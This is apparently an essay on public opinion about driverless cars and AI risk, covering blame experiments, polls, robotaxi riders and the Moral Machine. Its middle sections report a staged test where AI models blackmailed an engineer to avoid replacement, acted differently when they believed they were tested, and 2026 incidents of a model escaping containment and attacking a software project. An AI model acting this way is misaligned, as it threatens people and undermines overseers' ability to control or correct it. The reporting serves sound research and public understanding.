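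In five of the six scenarios, people blamed the autonomous system more than the human driver and trusted it less. The difference in blame was modest. Whether a person or a computer was driving accounted for only about 4% of the variation between participants. People also blamed the system more only when there was a collision, not after a near miss.

The exception was a scenario in which pedestrians step into the road from in front of a stopped bus, where people blamed the human driver more. Zhang and colleagues suspected this was because the accident was foreseeable. Anyone who sees a stopped bus can guess that some of its passengers will cross the road, and people expect this foresight more from a human driver than from a machine. The other accidents happened suddenly, and people expect a computer to react faster than a person could.

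They tested this explanation with 200 new participants and four scenarios, each in one version with clear warning signs and one without. In one scenario, a pedestrian at the kerb either faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out, or faces away and steps backwards into it. As predicted, people blamed the human more when there were clear warning signs and the machine more when there were not. This reversal in blame only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.032). People trusted the human driver more in both versions, although the gap was smaller when the warning signs were clear.

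People can blame a machine less than a person and still trust it less, partly because they bring their existing opinions with them. In the first experiment, people's trust in the autonomous system after an accident correlated at about 0.6 with their earlier trust in driverless cars. The corresponding correlations for human drivers were between 0.12 and 0.29. People seem to judge a human driver as an individual and a driverless car as an example of its kind, which is one way a scare could spread from one company's cars to another's.

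Expectations about ability cannot explain the whole double standard. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, participants read that neither braking nor swerving would prevent a death, so a better driver could not have prevented one either. In the first experiment, 360 participants rated how justifiable it was to kill either the person in the vehicle or one, two or five pedestrians. They gave higher ratings to actions that spared more lives, whether a human or the vehicle was driving. But they always rated a human driver's action as more justifiable than the same action by an autonomous vehicle. In a second experiment, naming the car Alina and describing it as if it had a mind reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

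This double standard is not universal. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's participants rated AI drivers no worse than human ones on average. Where it does exist, an ordinary accident with a parked car is enough to produce it, and driverless cars will have many more such accidents than dilemmas.

### Opinion after the Uber and Cruise crashes

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla using Autopilot crashed fatally. Claims Journal's *Robot Ride Fears Escalate Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018) reported that, in repeated surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA), the share of people afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose by ten percentage points after the two deaths.

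| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after the Uber and Tesla deaths | 73% |
| Early 2019 | More than 70% |
| Early 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2025, after the Cruise crash | About 60% |

The ten-point rise is too large to be sampling error. The late 2017 survey had 1,004 respondents, according to Fortune (2018), and with samples of that size a difference of more than about four points is unlikely to be chance. In *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018), AAA blamed the crashes. That is plausible, but fear had fallen by 15 points over the previous year without any event of comparable size to explain it, so the rise could also have had little to do with the crashes.

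If the crashes did cause the rise in fear, the effect lasted. Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reported that more than seven in ten drivers were still afraid a year later. By contrast, the experiments on warnings about AI measured nearly everything within minutes.

Some of the extra fear was reasonable. Self-driving test cars had driven roughly ten million miles in the United States by March 2018. Human drivers would have only about a one in nine chance of causing at least one fatal crash over that distance. The Uber death, which happened despite a backup driver who was supposed to prevent such a crash, was therefore weak evidence that the test cars were more dangerous than human drivers. It was not evidence about how the cars would perform several years later.

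The Cruise crash had no such visible effect. In October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's permits. But the large rise in fear in AAA's surveys came before the crash. Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports that fear rose from 55% to 68% in the year before the early 2023 survey, when only 9% of drivers said they trusted the vehicles. Trust was still at 9% in 2024, after the crash, and had risen to 13% by 2025, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

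The crash may have done little damage to trust because trust was already low. The victim also survived, and many people outside California may never have heard of Cruise. AAA's later surveys are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. About a quarter of drivers in 2023 said they were unsure, whereas in the poll that Shariff and colleagues quoted in 2017, 78% were afraid and 19% were trusting, which left only 3% for every other answer.

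A separate survey suggests that comfort with driverless cars has declined slowly rather than in response to any one crash. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) uses annual samples designed to represent the US population, and analyses drivers with some knowledge of vehicle automation. Between 2019 and 2025, these drivers became less comfortable with the idea of riding in robotaxis and private driverless cars, but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. A general fear of automation would not explain that difference. Their most common concern was that the technology would malfunction.

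Confidence in self-driving vehicles has changed little since 2023. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,898 American vehicle owners in April 2026. Fewer than one in four said they were comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. The company's confidence index, which runs from 0 to 100, was 37 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. From 2024 to 2026, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, so people had learned more about the technology without becoming more confident in it.

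When JD Power asked people about their concerns with self-driving cars, 60% named personal safety, 58% named how the car would handle emergencies, and 51% named its performance in difficult conditions such as bad weather. Some of those who mentioned emergencies may have been thinking of a forced choice between victims, but all three answers make sense as doubts about whether the car can drive. Trust also depended on what the car was carrying, since 54% had high trust in it to collect food and 31% to transport children.

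### People who have ridden in a driverless car

People who have ridden in self-driving cars are much more confident about them. J.D. Power (2024) found that 76% of those who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident about riding in a fully self-driving vehicle, compared with 34% of people who lived in a city with robotaxis but had not ridden in one, and 20% of the general population without that experience.

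This 56-point gap is far larger than the effect of any story or headline in the experiments, but much of it may have existed before anyone got into a car, because people who are terrified of robotaxis don't hail them. The 34% figure is less affected by this problem, since hardly anyone moves to a city for its robotaxis. The difference between 34% and 20% may therefore partly reflect the effect of seeing the cars drive safely every day. But the cities that companies chose for their first services also have unusual populations, and San Francisco's includes many people who work in technology.

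An earlier edition of the study, J.D. Power (2023), surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one. Those who thought robotaxis drove better than humans associated them with obeying traffic laws, while those who thought they drove worse mentioned collisions and abrupt, unnecessary stops. Both groups were judging the car's competence by things people can watch it do. A passenger could take hundreds of rides without learning anything about whom the car would protect in a dilemma.

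Even if riding caused the whole difference in confidence, too few people have done it to change national opinion much. Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) found that 4% of American adults said they had ridden in a self-driving car in the past month. If each of them became 56 points more likely to feel confident, the national figure would rise by about two points:

0.04 × 56 ≈ 2.2

The 4% figure is also probably too high, since it would mean about ten million riders in a month. Some respondents may have been counting cars with driver-assistance systems. Robotaxi use can therefore grow while national polls stay flat, even if most passengers enjoy the ride. To find out how much riding changes people's views, researchers could survey new customers before and after their first trip, or offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers.

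### Anthropic's blackmail test

With AI agents, the line between real and invented events is harder to draw. The most widely reported case of 2025 was a staged test, described in the safety report that Anthropic published in May for its new model, Claude Opus 4. The model acted as an assistant at an invented company and had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible for this was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values.

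A larger Anthropic study in June, *Agentic Misalignment*, tested 16 models from several companies in similar situations. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

TechCrunch, a technology news site, ran the headline "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". Anyone who read only the headline could reasonably have concluded that engineers had tried to switch off a working system and that it had threatened them. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", made the behaviour conditional, and its article explained that the test left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. But neither headline mentioned that the engineer and the affair were fictional. Some readers probably mistook the test for a real event, much as journalists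 mistook a thought experiment about a drone killing its operator for an actual test.

Critics objected that the setting was contrived, because the researchers had presented the model with a threat and a secret and left it almost no option but to use the secret. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming by AI models to 1970s research on teaching language to apes, which relied too much on striking anecdotes and too readily attributed human motives to its subjects.

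Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, that putting the important facts so close together might have prompted the behaviour, and that they knew of no such case in real use. They defended the test by arguing that, as companies give models more independence and more access to sensitive information, it is better to look for such behaviour before it does damage.

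"Agentic Misalignment" also examined whether the model chose blackmail because it thought the scenario was an exercise. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This makes the result harder to dismiss as play-acting, though a model's statements about its situation may not reliably show what determined its behaviour. It also suggests that a test that looks artificial could make a model seem safer than it is.

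The researchers' reply is a good defence of running the test, but it doesn't justify the impression the headlines gave, because the test doesn't show how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March to 43% at the end of June, just after this coverage, but most of that rise was probably part of a general souring on AI. Over the same period, the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose by five points, as did the shares who were very concerned about dependence on technology, declining creativity and people spending less time together. A blackmailing assistant has no obvious bearing on any of these. Concern about extinction rose by only one point more, which is within the margin of error of about four points on each poll.

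### The 2026 incidents and the focus groups

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that an OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. The incident was named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during a test that July. The institute knew of no harm from the attack.

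The Hugging Face incident came to light while the research firm Engagious was testing messages about the dangers of AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how they feel about each part of it. The firm held one round on July 28 and 29 and another on August 13 and 20.

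The script started with present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, and worked up to the possibility of catastrophe. The July version used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to take this possibility seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Engagious reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect", and that people no longer saw catastrophe as implausible fearmongering. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

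A real incident might be more persuasive than an executive's warning, partly because few people trust the executives. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University Poll survey from September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Listeners may also wonder why executives are still selling a product they consider so dangerous. An incident's persuasiveness does not depend on anyone's character in the same way, although people still have to believe the account of it.

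It can also be reasonable to change one's mind after a single incident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person thinks there is a 10% chance that developers are generally unable to keep control of their models. If that were true, they would be 90% sure of seeing an escape by now, and if it were false, only 30% sure. After learning of an escape, they should raise their 10% to:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.25

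The incident should more than double this person's belief that developers have a control problem. It gives much less support to the belief that AI will cause a catastrophe, because most of the steps between an escaped model and mass death have never happened. The August groups do not show whether people distinguished between these two beliefs.

They are also weak evidence that the incident caused the change. Focus groups are small, and Engagious reports neither how many people took part nor their dial scores. Participants were not randomly assigned to scripts, so the August group may already have been easier to persuade, or may have seen other news about AI in the meantime. The firm also changed several things at once. For the August script, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people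 dumber, which users did not believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Any of these changes could have made the rest of the message more believable.

The admission about science fiction also led people to mention films and television programmes, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Young and Carpenter found that reminding people of such films made no significant difference to most people's opinions of autonomous weapons. A real incident may give the films a relevance they lack by themselves, but we can't tell because the August script combined a real incident with science fiction.

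Researchers could use Anthropic's blackmail test for a cleaner comparison. They could give everyone the same account of the model's behaviour, but randomly vary whether people are told it happened at a real company, in a staged test or in a short story. If people were much more worried when they thought it was real, they would be treating it as evidence, as they should, whereas if the label made no difference, they would be reacting to the vividness of the story. Existing research gives conflicting hints. The focus groups suggest that it matters whether an event really happened, but in the study comparing single-victim stories with statistics, the most compelling story was about an invented future nerve agent attack.

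### Polls about the end of humanity

National polls show that fear of AI is widespread but has not risen equally among all groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while it barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of news, so if frightening events caused the rise, they raised concern only among liberals.

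Party politics is a likelier explanation for the difference. In late 2024, Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest (56% to 45%). According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), attitudes have since shifted along party lines. President Donald Trump, a Republican, has resisted calls to slow AI down, and his position may be influencing voters. Conservatives in the focus groups found the Hugging Face incident persuasive, but most participants had not heard of it until the firm told them, so this finding is consistent with the flat figure for conservatives.

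The rise in concern was also uneven. YouGov found in April 2023 that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. By late 2024, MarketingProfs reported, the share was 36%, even though AI had become much more capable and warnings of extinction had stayed in the news. People may have got used to the warnings.

Some people had complained that an earlier version of the 2023 poll primed respondents by first asking about a pause in AI development and mentioning "profound risks". YouGov moved that question to the end and asked about eight other possible causes of extinction alongside AI. The result was still 46%, so the complaint seems to have been wrong. AI ranked fifth, well behind nuclear weapons and world war, which each worried 66% of people.

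But fewer people (43%) were concerned about the end of the human race when the question didn't name a cause. This looks like the conjunction fallacy again and suggests that even a two-word scenario such as "nuclear weapons" can make a danger feel more serious.

Concern about AI was even higher in a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, after a summer of warnings about rogue agents. In that poll, 73% of people were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. This figure is not directly comparable with YouGov's, because it is easier to be concerned that something "could potentially threaten" human survival than that it will end the human race.

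Neither question measures how likely people think extinction is, since a person can be very concerned about a small chance of it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that did ask about likelihood. In that poll, 27% said that extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely without naming AI. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to call AI a top issue. Perhaps they felt that nobody could prevent it, or perhaps many of them did not quite mean their answer.

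Many Americans already expected AI to harm them before the summer. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that in March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. In September, after the Hugging Face incident, the share was 53%. An agent that escapes control makes a better story, but when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to do harm and only 33% said autonomous agents.

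Other polls from the same autumn had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that the public wants to slow development rather than stop it. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought so and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. It also quoted Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who was afraid of losing his job. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night, but his scenario involved no crashes.

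Polls of the same public can give different results when they offer different answer choices. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data, a research website, and found that more people were negative than positive in all five. The Pew and Gallup surveys offered a middle answer, and only 9% of people in each chose the positive one. Quinnipiac's March poll had no middle answer, and 34% chose the positive one. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey and by 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's, but both results could be accurate.

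Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, which excludes YouGov's polls. YouGov uses an online panel that anyone can join and adjusts the results to resemble the population. Its figures for liberals and conservatives may still be a fair guide to change over time if the panel attracts the same kinds of people each year, but they are less reliable than the other figures for measuring how many people are afraid.

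### What a trend can show about one story

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited.

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |
| 2026 | 52% |

Almost the whole increase came between 2022 and 2023. In that year ChatGPT appeared and millions of people tried it, prominent researchers warned of extinction, Colonel Hamilton told his story about the drone, and newspapers began to write about AI and jobs. Any of these could have caused the rise, and the table gives no reason to favor one over another. The figure has not visibly changed since then, even after the blackmail headlines. The 2026 survey ended on June 28, too early to reflect reactions to that summer's incidents.

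Other signs of growing hostility also came before the incidents. Semafor reported that in a May Gallup survey, nearly four in ten Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. A commentator who saw only autumn polls might attribute this earlier rise in hostility to the Hugging Face incident.

A flat trend does not prove that an incident had no effect either. The change in the national average depends on how many people hear about it:

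change in average = share who heard × average change among those who heard

If one person in five heard about the Hugging Face incident, and the share of them who expect harm from AI rose by ten points as a result, the national figure would rise by two points. If Quinnipiac's September poll was about the same size as its March poll, which had 1,397 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between them is nearly four points, so the polls could not reliably detect a two-point rise. Good news about AI in the same months, such as a medical discovery, could also have offset the rise.

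Pollsters can measure an incident's effect better when it happens in the middle of a survey. People who answered the day before are then a rough control group for people who answered the day after, because hardly anything else has changed. If the survey also asks about a worry unrelated to the incident, such as children's schoolwork, a rise in that worry would suggest that something other than the incident was affecting the answers. Asking people whether they had heard the news would help but wouldn't be enough by itself, since those who follow news about AI may have been more worried to begin with.

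## What dilemmas reveal about public values

According to the value claim, dilemma scenarios can show how people want a machine to behave when someone is bound to get hurt, because people's answers are stable and respond to what matters morally. Polls about fear of AI cannot show this. The biggest collection of answers for testing the claim comes from the Moral Machine website, which opened in June 2016.

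### How the Moral Machine worked

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions about driverless car crashes, made by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to the study's website saw two pictures of a car that could not avoid a fatal crash. The car either stayed on course and killed one group or swerved and killed another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

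Software generated the dilemmas in sessions of 13. Each dilemma involved two groups of one to five characters, drawn from a cast of 20 that included babies, executives, homeless people and pets. One dilemma in each session was completely random, and the other 12 comprised two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives. In every dilemma, the software also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

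Because these details were chosen at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each attribute separately. Their measure, the average marginal component effect, is the probability that a group with some attribute survives minus the probability that a group with the opposite attribute survives, averaged over everything else that varied. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects.

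| Preference | Effect |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 |
| Fit people over less fit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

Take the effect of age. In a dilemma about age, a younger group faces an older one and exactly one of them survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If they also differ by 0.49, then:

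P(young survive) = (1 + 0.49) ÷ 2 = 0.745

P(old survive) = (1 − 0.49) ÷ 2 = 0.255

Visitors therefore spared the younger group in about three of every four such dilemmas. This average doesn't show what share of visitors favour the young. Everyone might have spared the young three times out of four, perhaps making an exception when the young were jaywalking. Or half the visitors might have always spared the young while the other half chose on grounds other than age. Both patterns would produce about the same average, but visitors would be much more divided in the second case.

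Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices, and none of these reversed a preference. For example, both men and women tended to spare women over men, but the preference was weaker among men.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their nine effects were. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans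 over pets and stronger preferences for women and fit people. All three clusters gave about the same weight to obeying the law.

Some of these differences correlate with inequality and the rule of law. People in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more, and people in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. These patterns mean the answers are not only noise from a computer game. But we can't tell from the correlations whether the answers express values that people would defend or habits they would rather not have.

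The large number of decisions makes chance errors tiny, but the visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn that they may not represent their countries. A large sample also doesn't correct the bias if the question pushes people towards certain answers.

### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave people no way to say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. In their first study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered eight questions about how to program driverless cars. Some, chosen at random, had to pick which of two groups to kill to save the other, such as children or elderly people. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

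| Question | Answer when forced to choose | Chose equality (first study) | Chose equality (second study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men or women | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Old or young | 96.1% save the young | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Fewer or more lives | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results, so the other group answered differently because of the extra option. People who must choose will act on even a slight preference, as they did when they had to pick between two equally accurate drones. Almost nine in ten would save women over men if they had to decide, yet almost nobody wanted a car to take gender into account.

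In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues argued that the wording of the options made equality too attractive. Of the three options, only the equal one did not mention killing. It could just as accurately have described a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse.

This is a good objection, and Bigman and Gray partly answered it in their second study. They told 843 Americans that under the third option the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Some of the fall may be due to sampling, since the second study used a convenience sample, while participants in the first roughly resembled the two populations. Still, large majorities wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status,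 and a smaller majority wanted it to ignore age. The main exception among personal features was obeying the law, since 53.1% wanted to spare the law-abiding.

In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's also depended on people's age, gender and status. Nearly 90% chose the first.

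In unpublished data from Awad and colleagues, 585,531 visitors to the Moral Machine completed 13 dilemmas and then chose to adjust nine sliders to show how much each attribute should matter. The middle of a slider meant equal treatment. Preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding remained strong, while the most common position on gender and fitness was the middle. People's slider settings clearly conflicted with their earlier choices only on social status, where they had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equality on the slider.

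The sliders probably understate the desire for equality. Each one started at a position the software had estimated from the person's own choices, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may not have wanted to contradict those choices. They also point out that "equal treatment" could mean either ignoring personal characteristics or choosing at random. A car that chose at random would kill the larger group about half the time, and hardly anyone wants that.

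The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. People want to save more lives whichever way researchers ask, and in both sets of data many of them care whether pedestrians obey the law. They mostly don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status, so the preference for high-status characters in the finding about unequal countries looks more like a prejudice than a value. Age remains unresolved, because most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore it, while most people who used the slider favoured the young.

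Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but no one would conclude that the public wanted cars to discriminate by race.

### Perspective, time and a seat without a steering wheel

Another test of the value claim is whether people's answers depend on details that should not matter. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven such studies, using dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine's. In the first, Americans decided whether a car should kill its one passenger or one pedestrian. They imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and had either five or 30 seconds to answer.

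Of the people in a hurry, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with more time. Perspective made less difference. People who imagined being the pedestrian sacrificed the pedestrian in 22.8% of their choices. People who imagined being the passenger did so in 32.4%, so even they usually chose to sacrifice themselves.

The effect of time is less certain than it appears from these figures. The survey software let people overrun the limit, so Frank and colleagues removed everyone in the hurried group who took more than seven seconds and everyone in the other group who took less. This excluded about a quarter of the participants and left only quick deciders in one group and only slow deciders in the other. Quick and slow deciders may differ in other ways.

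The seventh study, run in a Danish laboratory, avoided the problem because the software enforced the time limit. Each of the 128 participants made 84 decisions. Time pressure lowered the odds of sacrificing pedestrians by 29%, compared with 56% in the first study. The dilemmas were also more varied, so the exclusions may not explain the whole difference. Perspective had a larger effect than it had online, perhaps because every participant answered from all three points of view and would easily have noticed the change.

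A hurried person might spare the pedestrian only because swerving feels natural. Frank and colleagues tested this by reversing the car's path, so that it would hit a barrier and kill its passenger unless it swerved into the pedestrian. The answers hardly changed. This helps explain why people under time pressure chose to swerve more often in the survey described earlier, which had a 15-second limit and a "no preference" button. Swerving always spared the pedestrians in that survey, so participants may have been protecting pedestrians rather than favouring a manoeuvre. The survey found no effect of perspective. Its participants were most likely to press "no preference" when there were as many people in the car as on the road.

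In their fifth study, with 302 participants, Frank and colleagues showed the passenger in either the front or the back seat. The car drove itself and the picture showed no steering wheel, so neither seat gave any control. Yet among people who imagined being the passenger, 18.4% chose to sacrifice the pedestrian when the passenger sat in front, compared with 44.9% when the passenger sat in the back. People apparently treated the person in front as a driver, with a driver's responsibility.

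The seat should not matter, so this result weakens the value claim, but it does not refute it, because most people spared the pedestrian in both versions. The third study, in which the car carried two passengers, was less reassuring. Among people who imagined being the lone pedestrian, 4.3% sacrificed the pedestrian when they were in a hurry, but 60% did when they had time. The exact figures mean little because there were fewer than 300 people across six groups. If the reversal is real, however, researchers could get either majority by changing how long people have to answer.

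People's answers are steadier when more lives are at stake. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) first reports an online experiment, run from Düsseldorf, with 325 mostly young people. A car had to kill either its passenger or one, two, five or ten pedestrians. People who imagined being the passenger were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, but their willingness grew with the number of pedestrians. With five or ten pedestrians, the overwhelming majority of people who imagined being a pedestrian or an observer wanted to save the larger group, with no significant difference between those two perspectives.

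Across their experiments, Mayer and colleagues found that people were generally willing to sacrifice themselves to save many others. In the last experiment, they asked the question indirectly to check whether people were just trying to look noble, and found no sign that they were. Self-interest is therefore real but limited, at least in what people say a car should do, which is easier than buying a car that would do it.

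If people's perspective in a dilemma biases their judgment, researchers could ask them to judge it from outside the situation. Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, gave 430 Czechs one of two versions of a dilemma. Some imagined sitting in the car, and others imagined voting in a referendum on how all such cars should behave. Zackova and Romportl concluded that the referendum version was less biased and recommended it for public consultations.

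Asking people to judge as observers is sensible when setting rules that apply to everyone, but observers are not automatically neutral. When Frank and colleagues pooled their first six studies, observers answered much like passengers and differed significantly from pedestrians, which they suggest is because most participants used cars a lot. In Mayer and colleagues' first experiment, observers' answers were closer to those of pedestrians.

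### Choosing without knowing who you would be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a more thorough way to make people impartial. They should choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will occupy. Suppose a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and you are equally likely to be any of the 11 people. Your chance of dying depends on the car's rule:

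Protect the passenger: 10 ÷ 11 ≈ 91%

Protect the pedestrians: 1 ÷ 11 ≈ 9%

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports that people who had first used veil-of-ignorance reasoning went on to make more utilitarian choices, meaning choices that do the most good overall. The effect appeared in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a decision about which charity should get a real donation, and a question about policy for driverless cars. The studies ruled out some simpler explanations, namely that the effect came from people sticking to their first answer, practicing thinking about probabilities, or seeing things from someone else's point of view.

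Veil-of-ignorance reasoning can also change people's minds where self-interest is obvious. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues report two preregistered studies, of 414 and 1,276 people, that asked who should get a scarce ventilator during the Covid-19 pandemic. Older participants opposed giving priority to younger patients, but supported it if they first considered which policy they would want without knowing their own age.

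This version of the veil of ignorance favours a utilitarian answer from the start, because someone with an equal chance of being anybody can serve their own interests by choosing to save the most people. Choosing that answer therefore doesn't show that people are utilitarians once they stop being selfish. Rawls rejected the assumption of equal chances, and argued that people behind the veil would give priority to whoever ended up worst off.

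Martin and colleagues' experiment with the two roles is better evidence that people care about the number of lives saved for its own sake, because participants still preferred to save the ten when neither rule was safer for the person choosing.

### Whether the cases are evidence at all

Philosophers disagree about what to make of these answers, even when the answers are consistent. One defence of using unrealistic dilemmas is that they work like controlled experiments, as when researchers testing a drug vary only the drug and keep everything else the same. Paulo and colleagues say the most promising reply to critics of unrealistic cases is along these lines. The reply relies on the contrast between people's answers to two similar cases, rather than on the answer to either one. Both cases are equally unrealistic, so the lack of realism can't explain why people answer them differently.

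Frank and colleagues' laboratory study is a strong example of the method. The odds that people would sacrifice pedestrians were 3.6 times as high when a pedestrian was crossing against a red light. The study varied the number of people, the presence of children and the path of the car separately, so the light itself must have made the difference. An earlier online study found the opposite, but its picture was ambiguous, and people may have thought the car was running the light.

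This defence assumes that a feature matters as much to people in real traffic as it does in the simplified case, which may not be true. People might care a great deal about a jaywalker's fault when one of two deaths is certain, but very little when the car could give everyone a bit more room.

Other philosophers object to what the cases leave out. Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, collects eight differences between trolley cases and the choices that designers of driverless cars face. In a trolley case, one bystander decides in an instant and knows what will happen. Many people set the rules for cars, long in advance and without knowing the outcome of any particular crash. Other road users react to what the car does, and the same situation recurs. Trolley cases also set aside moral and legal responsibility.

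The Moral Machine told visitors only that the car's brakes had suddenly failed, not whether anyone was to blame, which is a serious omission. If the brakes failed because the owner had ignored a warning light for a month, many people would think the owner should bear more of the risk than a pedestrian on a crossing.

In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris attacked the Moral Machine project for neglecting the law. His main example, as Paulo and colleagues describe it, is the English case of two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a cabin boy to save themselves and a third man. The court rejected necessity as a defence to murder. Harris thinks the project rests on the assumption that a car may kill an innocent person to save others, which is the very issue the law has struggled with.

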